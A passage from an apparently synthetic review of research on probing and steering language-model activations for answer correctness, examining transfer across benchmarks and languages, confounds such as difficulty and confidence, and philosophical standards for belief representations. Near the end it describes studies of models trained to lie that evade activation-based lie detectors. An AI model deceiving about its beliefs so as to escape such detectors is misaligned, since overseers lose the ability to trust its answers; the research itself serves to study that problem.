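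Armstrong and colleagues tested a similar idea on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method chooses among given answers to a multiple-choice question:

1. They took 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options each.
2. They ran each question through the model once with the right answer attached and once with each wrong answer, and recorded the activations at the last token, scaled to length one.
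3. For each question, they subtracted the average for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one. The average of these differences over the 50 questions is the direction.
4. On new questions, they chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along the direction.

The comparison with wrong answers in step 3 is essential. Subtracting the activations for a question with no answer attached gave a direction that was more consistent across questions but mostly encoded the presence of an answer. It chose the right answer only 27.6 percent of the time in Gemma 2 2B. Comparing with wrong answers instead raised this to 66.5 percent.

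The baseline chooses the answer with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. With 50 examples, the method beat this baseline by 10 to 32 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The test questions were new but came from the same benchmark as the examples, so these headline results don't measure transfer between datasets.

The next table does. Except in the last row, it shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the direction from ARC-Challenge.

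| Test benchmark | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, new questions | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU, biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU, chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU, world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

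A direction learned from science questions also works well on world history questions. It helps much less on TruthfulQA than a direction learned there, and it lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most natural ending for a short text. Armstrong and colleagues take this loss as a sign that the direction for HellaSwag may point slightly against the one for facts. But their method discards the model's own probabilities, so a direction with no information about HellaSwag would also cause a large loss. Only accuracy clearly below the 25 percent expected from guessing would show that the direction points the wrong way.

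They explain the pattern by the angles between the directions. Directions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA had cosine similarities of at most 0.31, and mostly below 0.17 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). They conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly independent parts of their activation space, which would explain why Orgad and colleagues' probes failed to transfer.

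Their own results show that a low cosine doesn't rule out transfer. In the small Qwen model, the directions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU biology were nearly perpendicular, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by 20.4 points. The direction from MMLU biology itself didn't raise it at all. It came from only 10 to 30 examples and may have been mostly noise. Noise alone lowers the cosine. If two estimates of the same direction each contain independent noise whose length is $r$ times that of the true direction, their expected cosine is about

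$$\frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

or 0.2 when $r = 2$. The useful comparison is therefore with the cosine between directions from two separate sets of ARC questions, and not with 1.

Another reason for caution about the TruthfulQA results is that the questions invite misconceptions, so a right answer often denies what a wrong one asserts, as in "Nothing happens". A direction that represents denial could separate many right answers from wrong ones without containing any information about the facts. A classifier trained only on the answer text could measure this effect.

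Finally, Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had generated for each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answer and 46.7 percent for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the weak result to the change from short exam answers to longer free text. Another difference is that the wrong answers in the TriviaQA experiment came from the model itself, which presumably assigned them fairly high probability, rather than from exam writers, as in ARC-Challenge.

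### Correcting a model's probabilities

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report more general transfer. They trained a small neural network on 10,000 multiple-choice questions, half about common sense and half about reading comprehension. For each possible answer, the network receives the model's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, and predicts how far the model's probability $p_j$ is from the ideal value of 1 for the right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The method then adjusts the probabilities:

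$$p'_j \propto \max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde{r}_j,\ 0)$$

Here $\tilde{r}_j$ is the predicted correction, shifted so that each question's corrections sum to zero, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. If a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10, and the corrections are +0.10, −0.05, −0.03 and −0.02, the first answer rises to 0.45 and the second falls to 0.35, so the first now ranks highest.

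This method uses a detector to choose among answers. It changes the final probabilities, not the activations, though Miao and colleagues call it steering. They selected the layer and strength on validation questions from the training benchmarks, then tested on four completely held-out benchmarks. The table gives accuracy averaged over three models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Held-out benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
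|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 49.4% | 63.8% | 14.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.1% | 70.6% | 10.5 |
| HellaSwag (natural endings) | 78.4% | 81.9% | 3.5 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 47.2% | 49.1% | 1.9 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 14 percent, which is relative to the original accuracy and equals 7.6 percentage points. The gains are large for science and small for mathematics, so the results agree with those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues more than the claim of a "general-purpose correctness subspace" implies.

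The gain on HellaSwag seems to contradict the losses Armstrong and colleagues found there. Part of the explanation is probably that CORAL starts from the model's own probabilities, so accuracy stays close to where it was if the corrections contain little information about a new task. The training questions about common sense are also closer to HellaSwag than science questions are.

Both studies use baselines that score each answer by how probable its text is. This score depends on length and wording as well as accuracy, so a right answer with a rare technical term may score lower than a common phrase. A detector that learned to correct for this would help on any benchmark scored the same way, whatever the subject. Showing the model all the options and asking for a letter would give a better baseline.

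Miao and colleagues also trained SAEs and ablated 300 features one at a time, choosing them partly for their correlation with the ideal correction. On average, each ablation changed calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by about 0.01 percentage points. Strengthening 128 of the most helpful features together lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. They conclude that information about correctness is spread over many features. Other results in the paper are consistent with this. For example, it took 526 of one model's 960 attention heads to account for 80 percent of the predictive signal.

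This doesn't show that SAE features transfer worse than raw activations. The SAE experiments changed the model's activations, while CORAL changed its final probabilities, and Miglani and colleagues showed that detecting errors can work when steering does not. To compare SAE features with raw activations directly, one would train the same network on SAE features, use it to correct the probabilities, and test it on the same four benchmarks.

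### Stability within a single task

A direction for correctness can depend on the exact label even when the dataset stays the same. Nwadike and colleagues examined this in their tiny model trained on one number puzzle. They computed directions from 115,367 of the model's solutions and held out 16,114 of them to test the probes. The held-out solutions are for the same puzzle, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between tasks.

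They compared two directions at the same token, one for whether the target is still reachable and one for whether the final answer is correct. The two agreed best when computed as differences of means in the attention heads, with a cosine similarity of around 0.5. Directions for the final answer were more stable from one token to the next within a calculation, again mainly in the attention heads.

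Even in the attention heads, where the directions were most stable, steering with them didn't consistently make the model's next step more likely to keep the target reachable.

### What accounts for the pattern

The number of features or activations combined explains little of the variation in results between datasets. Groups of five SAE features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve the best results on the other datasets. The trivia direction uses every activation in a layer but fails on GSM8K. Miao and colleagues found that simpler probes performed about as well as their four-layer network. Combining many features probably strengthens a signal but doesn't make it more general.

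Token position matters more, especially for mathematics. A model may already have retrieved the answer by the end of a trivia question, but at the end of a word problem it still has to do much of the calculation and could make a mistake. This would explain why the trivia direction transfers to simple sums but not to GSM8K, and why the probes in the number puzzle become more accurate as the solution proceeds. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest testing probes throughout a solution. However, position cannot explain the losses on HellaSwag, because Armstrong and colleagues read the last token of the answer on every benchmark.

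The kind of label is a better explanation in those cases. Two datasets can use the same word for different labels, and the same features may not separate both. The correct answer to a science question is a fact, while the correct ending in HellaSwag is the one that sounds natural. In SQuAD, "unanswerable" means that the passage doesn't contain the answer, while in the celebrity questions it means that the name wasn't in the model's training data.

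Task similarity is consistent with most of the results, but researchers need to specify which kind of similarity matters before they see the scores. Questions about Olympic medals are closer to trivia in subject and format than sums are, yet the trivia direction works much better on sums. Transfer may depend on why the model fails. A model often fails on trivia, cities and birth years because the name is obscure, and on sums because the numbers are large and therefore rare in its training text. Most questions about medals name well-known countries and sports, and GSM8K uses everyday words and small numbers, so familiarity is a weaker predictor of success on both.

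Researchers could test whether familiarity explains the trivia direction's success by grouping the questions according to how often their names or numbers occur in a large collection of text. A drop in AUROC to about 0.5 within each group would mean that it does. The same check would be useful for transfer between languages, since a name that is obscure in English is often obscure in Korean too.

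A stricter test would change the language and the questions together. Song and colleagues could run one with the data they already have, using the features selected on English and Korean maths to steer the model on Korean psychology questions. If this raised accuracy more than steering with equally active random features, neither the content of the maths problems nor the fitting of features to the test questions could explain the gain.

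## What transfer shows about an internal notion of accuracy

Successful transfer can support several claims about a model, some much stronger than others. The table lists four in order of strength, with the kind of result that would support each.

| Claim | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Correctness can be read from the activations | A detector separates right from wrong answers to new questions better than a classifier that sees only the questions |
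| The same feature carries it in several languages | A feature selected in one language, and then frozen, separates right from wrong answers in others |
| The model uses that feature | Steering or ablating it changes accuracy in several languages, while equally active random features do not |
| The feature represents accuracy | It still separates right from wrong answers when researchers hold constant whatever usually accompanies accuracy |

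### Reading, sharing and using the signal

There is good evidence that correctness can be read from a model's activations, at least when the model is given answers that someone else wrote. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions from TruthfulQA, each followed by a right or wrong answer from the dataset. Probes on raw activations separated the two with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Every question came with both kinds of answer, so question difficulty cannot explain the result. A simpler method worked about as well as a trained probe. It reduced the activations to the few dimensions most related to the labels, averaged the right and wrong answers separately, and classified new answers by the nearer average. Individual features of public SAEs explained less than 6 percent of the variance, so the result does not single out any one feature.

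Results are weaker for answers that models produce themselves. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over baselines that used the prompt and the question's category. The paper suggests this is because some internal state must produce a model's decision to refuse, but the model need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that depends on how the answer relates to the world.

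In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested whether languages share the signal. They trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's answers to French questions and applied it to the same questions in five other languages. The probe combined raw activations from all layers, read at the end of either the prompt or the answer.

| Language | Answers correct | AUROC, end of prompt | AUROC, end of answer |
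|---|---|---|---|
| French (source) | 18% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Transfer is almost complete for Spanish and Russian but poor for Japanese, even though a probe trained on Japanese reached an AUROC of about 0.87. Averaged over the five target languages, the AUROC is 0.67 at the end of the prompt and 0.74 at the end of the answer, so nearly three quarters of the advantage over guessing is present before the model has written anything. Because the probe draws on thousands of activations, these results are better evidence that the languages share a signal than that they share a single feature.

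To test whether models use the signal, Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations while the models answered TruthfulQA questions. In Qwen2-7B, steering one way raised the error rate from 56 to 61 percent, and steering the other way lowered it to 52 percent. Random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than a point. Across six models, the difference between the two extremes ranged from 2.8 to 10 points. The control results are more convincing than those in Song and colleagues' maths experiments, where random features sometimes did as well as the selected ones.

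In Qwen2-7B, improvement over the unsteered model accounts for less than half of the 9.1-point range, or roughly 25 of 617 questions. Cho and colleagues describe these questions as held out, but they also write that the causal tests used each dataset's training portion, so the probe may have been trained on some of them. They did not test whether the direction has the same effect on other datasets.

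They also removed the direction from the activations of five models, and the detectors' AUROC fell to about 0.5. They therefore call the direction "necessary", but this test shows only that the detectors depend on it. To show that the model depends on it too, researchers would have to remove the direction while the model answers questions and count the errors.

### Rival explanations

A feature that transfers and has a causal effect could still represent something that merely correlates with accuracy. Researchers can test each of the main alternative explanations.

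| Alternative | Prediction if the feature tracks the alternative | Prediction if it tracks accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | It has the same value for right and wrong answers to the same question | It differs between them |
| Confidence | It has similar values for confident mistakes and confident right answers | It separates right from wrong among equally probable answers |
| Familiarity with the entity | It separates famous from obscure names | It separates right from wrong facts about equally famous names |
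| Answer format | It changes when a right answer is reworded | It changes when the same words answer a question they don't fit |
| Routing through English | It follows success in English, or similarity to English text | It follows success in the language of the answer |

It is hard to tell whether a detector tracks accuracy or the model's confidence, because the two usually go together. Cho and colleagues compared their method with P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets, and the method based on averages had 0.91 to 0.97. On these datasets, a detector that tracked only confidence would do about as well as one that tracked accuracy.

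TruthfulQA is different because its questions invite misconceptions that models confidently repeat. On this dataset, P(True) scored 0.48 and the method based on averages scored 0.93. This is the best evidence that the signal is more than confidence, though a direction that represents denial could give the same result. Cho and colleagues showed that length alone predicts almost nothing and that the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.926 on unseen paraphrases. The paraphrase result doesn't rule out the denial explanation, because an answer like "Nothing happens" is still a denial when paraphrased.

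The cross-language results of Kyriakou and colleagues don't separate the two explanations. The average probability of an answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese. It nearly matched the French probe in Spanish and Russian and did much better in Japanese. Researchers could group answers by this probability and check whether the probe still works within each group.

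Another way to separate accuracy from confidence is to have the model play a character with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly in comparisons of right and wrong answers given under the same persona prompt.

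Grouping questions by how often the names in them occur in text would control for familiarity. In a study of several languages, researchers should count occurrences in the language of the question, because a Korean politician may be mentioned far more often in Korean text than in English.

A probe meant to detect accuracy can respond to an answer's format instead, even when the question stays the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a model's right and wrong answers to the same question. A probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of the pairs. But in a second set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually stated its final choice earlier. The probe correctly ranked 76 percent of the pairs where this happened and only 52 percent of the rest, so it seems to have detected mostly when the model committed to an answer. One remedy is to compare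 identical answers to different questions. For example, "Myanmar" is the correct country for Mandalay but not for Hanoi, and the answer's wording, length and position can be the same in both cases.

Routing through English means that a model handles a Korean question partly with the representations it uses for English. A feature might measure how well this conversion worked. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that activations for languages with a moderate amount of training text align more closely with English mainly on problems the model solves. Similarity to English could therefore predict success in those languages, but not within English, where every answer is equally English. The French probe still had an AUROC of 0.70 on English answers, so it must detect something else as well. The feature could also indicate whether the model would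 succeed in English, which would make it very similar to a measure of difficulty.

### Difficulty and discordant questions

Difficulty is a serious alternative explanation because detectors transfer well even when they have no information about the model's answer. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, translated 3,000 maths problems into nine languages and sampled five answers per problem in each language. They trained probes on activations at the end of the English prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the English probe had an average AUROC of 0.729 in the other languages, compared with 0.758 for probes trained in each language. A detector that uses only activations from the prompt can only rank problems by how likely the model is to solve them.

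*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) finds that almost all reports of hidden states that predict the outcome of reasoning lack a control for problem difficulty. Models do represent difficulty in some form. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a probe's output remained correlated with difficulty after the researchers controlled for the model's uncertainty about the next token.

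A hypothetical example shows how well a detector can perform by tracking only question difficulty. A model answers the same 100 questions in English and Korean. A detector gives each question an error score of 1 if the English answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and researchers use the same score for the Korean answer.

| Outcome | Questions | Error score | Korean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 40 | 0 | Right |
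| Wrong in both languages | 30 | 1 | Wrong |
| Right only in English | 20 | 0 | Wrong |
| Right only in Korean | 10 | 1 | Right |

There are 50 wrong and 50 right Korean answers, which make 2,500 pairs of one wrong and one right answer:

- The wrong answer has the higher score in 30 × 40 = 1,200 pairs.
- The right answer has the higher score in 20 × 10 = 200 pairs.
- The scores are equal in 30 × 10 + 20 × 40 = 1,100 pairs, which count half.

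The AUROC in Korean is therefore

$$\frac{1200 + 0.5 \times 1100}{2500} = 0.70$$

The score contains no information about the Korean answers beyond what the English result implies, although this looks like successful transfer. It is wrong on all 30 discordant questions, passing the 20 wrong Korean answers and flagging the 10 right ones, so its AUROC on those questions alone is zero.

Discordant questions are informative because they hold the question constant while the outcome changes. Suppose a score depends only on the question, and let $a$ be its AUROC for Korean answers to the discordant questions. In English, every right answer in this set becomes a wrong one and vice versa, so the AUROC is $1-a$. The average is

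$$\frac{a + (1-a)}{2} = 0.5$$

In the example, the score has an AUROC of 0 in Korean and 1 in English, so the average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if the feature is more active on all Korean text, because each AUROC compares answers within one language. An average reliably above 0.5 would show that the feature responds to something about success in the particular language.

Researchers need to run this test in both languages. For example, the questions that a model answers correctly only in Korean may mostly be about Korea. A feature for Korean topics could then look like an excellent detector on discordant questions in one language, but it would do equally badly in the other.

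The test also needs a lot of data. With 20 wrong and 10 right answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. With 2,000 questions in the same proportions, 600 would be discordant and the standard error would fall to about 0.025. Passing the test would not rule out confidence or familiarity, since a model's confidence and its familiarity with a name can also differ between languages.

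No study seems to report how well a transferred detector performs on discordant questions alone. Kyriakou and colleagues and Paganelli and colleagues graded answers to the same questions in several languages, so their data would allow this, but their main results combine all questions. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a related measure, the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in another language. In the example, this would be 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. The measure leaves out the 10 questions the model gets right only in Korean, and the paper's probes are fitted separately for each language.

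### How truthfulness varies by language

Average accuracy does not show how many questions are discordant, meaning right in one language and wrong in the other. In the example, the model gets 60 questions right in English and 50 in Korean, a gap of 10, but 30 questions are discordant.

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) used professional translations of TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque to measure the gap. It tested 12 models, half of them base models, with a trained language model as the judge. The table gives average percentages.

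| Measure | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers, assistant models | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Truthful answers, base models | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Informative answers, base models | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |

The assistant models were least truthful in Basque, the language with the fewest resources. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues asked what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, all the models answered in Basque that you get two new earthworms.

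TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and the base models gave such answers more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English. As a result, they misleadingly seem more truthful in Galician than in English. A detector of evasive answers would also seem to detect truthfulness better in Galician than in English, and steering that makes a model evasive could lower its measured error rate.

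Some apparent discordance between languages comes from the translation. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues replaced the professional translations with machine translations, the overall scores hardly changed, but on average about 100 of the 817 answers received a different label, often because of a synonym. About 12 percent of questions can therefore be discordant between two translations into the same language, so this figure is a baseline for judging discordance between languages.

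Translation errors add to the problem. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an MGSM question in which every second glass is cheaper. In the German version, every additional glass is cheaper, so the answers differ. The paper also reports correct answers that the grading software failed to read. A good discordant set would include only questions whose translations have been checked and that the model consistently gets right in one language and wrong in the other over repeated attempts.

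### Standards for a representation of truth

Philosophers have proposed standards for when an internal state counts as a representation of truth or a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, start from the failure of existing probing methods. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements about animals, cities and other topics. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of new statements about scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 percent of their negations. Adding the un-negated scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to 53 to 60 percent.

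They argue that more varied data would help but not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only train and test on statements whose truth they can label, and these tend to be uncontroversial. A probe might therefore detect "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online", which match truth on every statement in the dataset.

They also argue that accurate information in a model's activations is not necessarily something the model believes. If your uncle is always wrong about whether a stock will rise or fall, you can make accurate forecasts by reversing his, but he does not believe your forecasts or act on them when he buys stocks. A probe can likewise extract accurate predictions that the model never uses.

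Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** The state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** It follows logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
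- **Uniformity:** Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** The model relies on it, in a way appropriate to a belief, to decide what to write.

Transfer between languages mainly tests coherence, because a translation is a kind of rewording, while transfer between datasets tests uniformity. The evidence for uniformity is less favorable. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the probes' average AUROC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model.

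Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a method could use several locations instead of a single direction and still be uniform, if researchers could predict where to find the representation for each kind of sentence. They mention that SAEs may change what uniformity looks like. However, if a direction meant "true" for one subject and "false" for another, researchers would have to read it differently for each.

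Use is the hardest condition to test because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. A model trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, but it writes something different than an honest model would. By contrast, if researchers change a representation of grammatical number from plural to singular, they know the model should write "is" instead of "are".

A representation of belief would also be a poor detector of some errors. If a model believes that cutting an earthworm in half produces two, its belief state should mark that claim as true. Cho and colleagues explain the failure of P(True) on TruthfulQA by arguing that the output reflects what the model believes, not whether the belief is correct. If so, their probe found something other than the model's beliefs. The model may instead represent the misconception as false but repeat it because people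 often do. The steering results give this some support, though most wrong answers remained wrong.

The difference between a belief and an error signal also matters for discordant questions. When asked where Mandalay is, the model answers "Myanmar" in English and "India" in Swahili. A coherent belief about Mandalay would be the same in both languages, but an error signal should differ because only the Swahili answer is wrong. Researchers could give the model both claims in both languages and compare the activations with those from its own answers.

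### Detectors that don't need to meet the standards

A detector can be useful without any of this. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that trusting a system doesn't always require looking inside it, for example when its uncertainty estimates are reliable. The invented score that only records success in English flags 40 Korean answers. A reviewer who can check only 40 answers would find 30 errors by checking those, instead of the 20 expected from a random choice. The score can't help choose between an English and a Korean answer that disagree, because it gives both the same value.

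Paganelli and colleagues used such predictions to choose which of several models should answer each maths problem. With probes trained on ten languages together, this solved 86.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.9 percent for always using the model with the best average, and cut the estimated cost by 13 percent. For this purpose, the probes can detect either difficulty or accuracy, but their probabilities need to be reliable. With English probes, the success rate was only 80.8 percent, and adjusting their probabilities raised it to 85.0 percent.

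More is at stake when someone uses a detector to find out whether a model is lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they appear to believe, and used the models' written reasoning to check those beliefs. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Cooney concludes that such detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. According to the paper's online summary, they may still be useful alongside other tools.

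Knowing what a detector tracks also helps predict where it will fail. A detector that tracks difficulty should miss errors on questions that look easy, and one that tracks confidence should miss misconceptions the model holds confidently. An AUROC from one benchmark doesn't reveal either weakness.

### What failed transfer does not show

Failed transfer is evidence against a particular shared feature or direction, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information about accuracy in the new setting. For instance, the English detector failed on SILMA's Arabic answers, while an Arabic counterpart worked well.

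A probe can fail to transfer between two settings even when they share a signal. Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, although new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Reversing the worst score would turn it into 0.82, so that probe had found relevant information with the wrong sign. Cho and colleagues then trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on a dataset left out of training. For the five assistant models, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. A probe trained on one dataset can apparently learn patterns specific to that dataset and miss a signal that several datasets share.

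The same may be true of languages, though the effect seems smaller. When Paganelli and colleagues replaced the English training prompts with the same number spread over ten languages, the average AUROC across their eight model configurations rose from 0.697 to 0.724.

If a detector doesn't work in its source language, we can't learn anything from its failure in other languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) examines probes for subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, using raw activations from one multilingual model. Transfer was worse between languages whose grammars differed more (correlation −0.66), but for four languages the probe did no better than chance even in its source language. Steering worked, but its effect did not vary with grammatical distance in the same proportion as detection did, so poor detection in a distant language does not imply that steering will fail there.

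A probe at the end of the prompt may also fail on mathematics because it reads the activations before the model has made its mistake.
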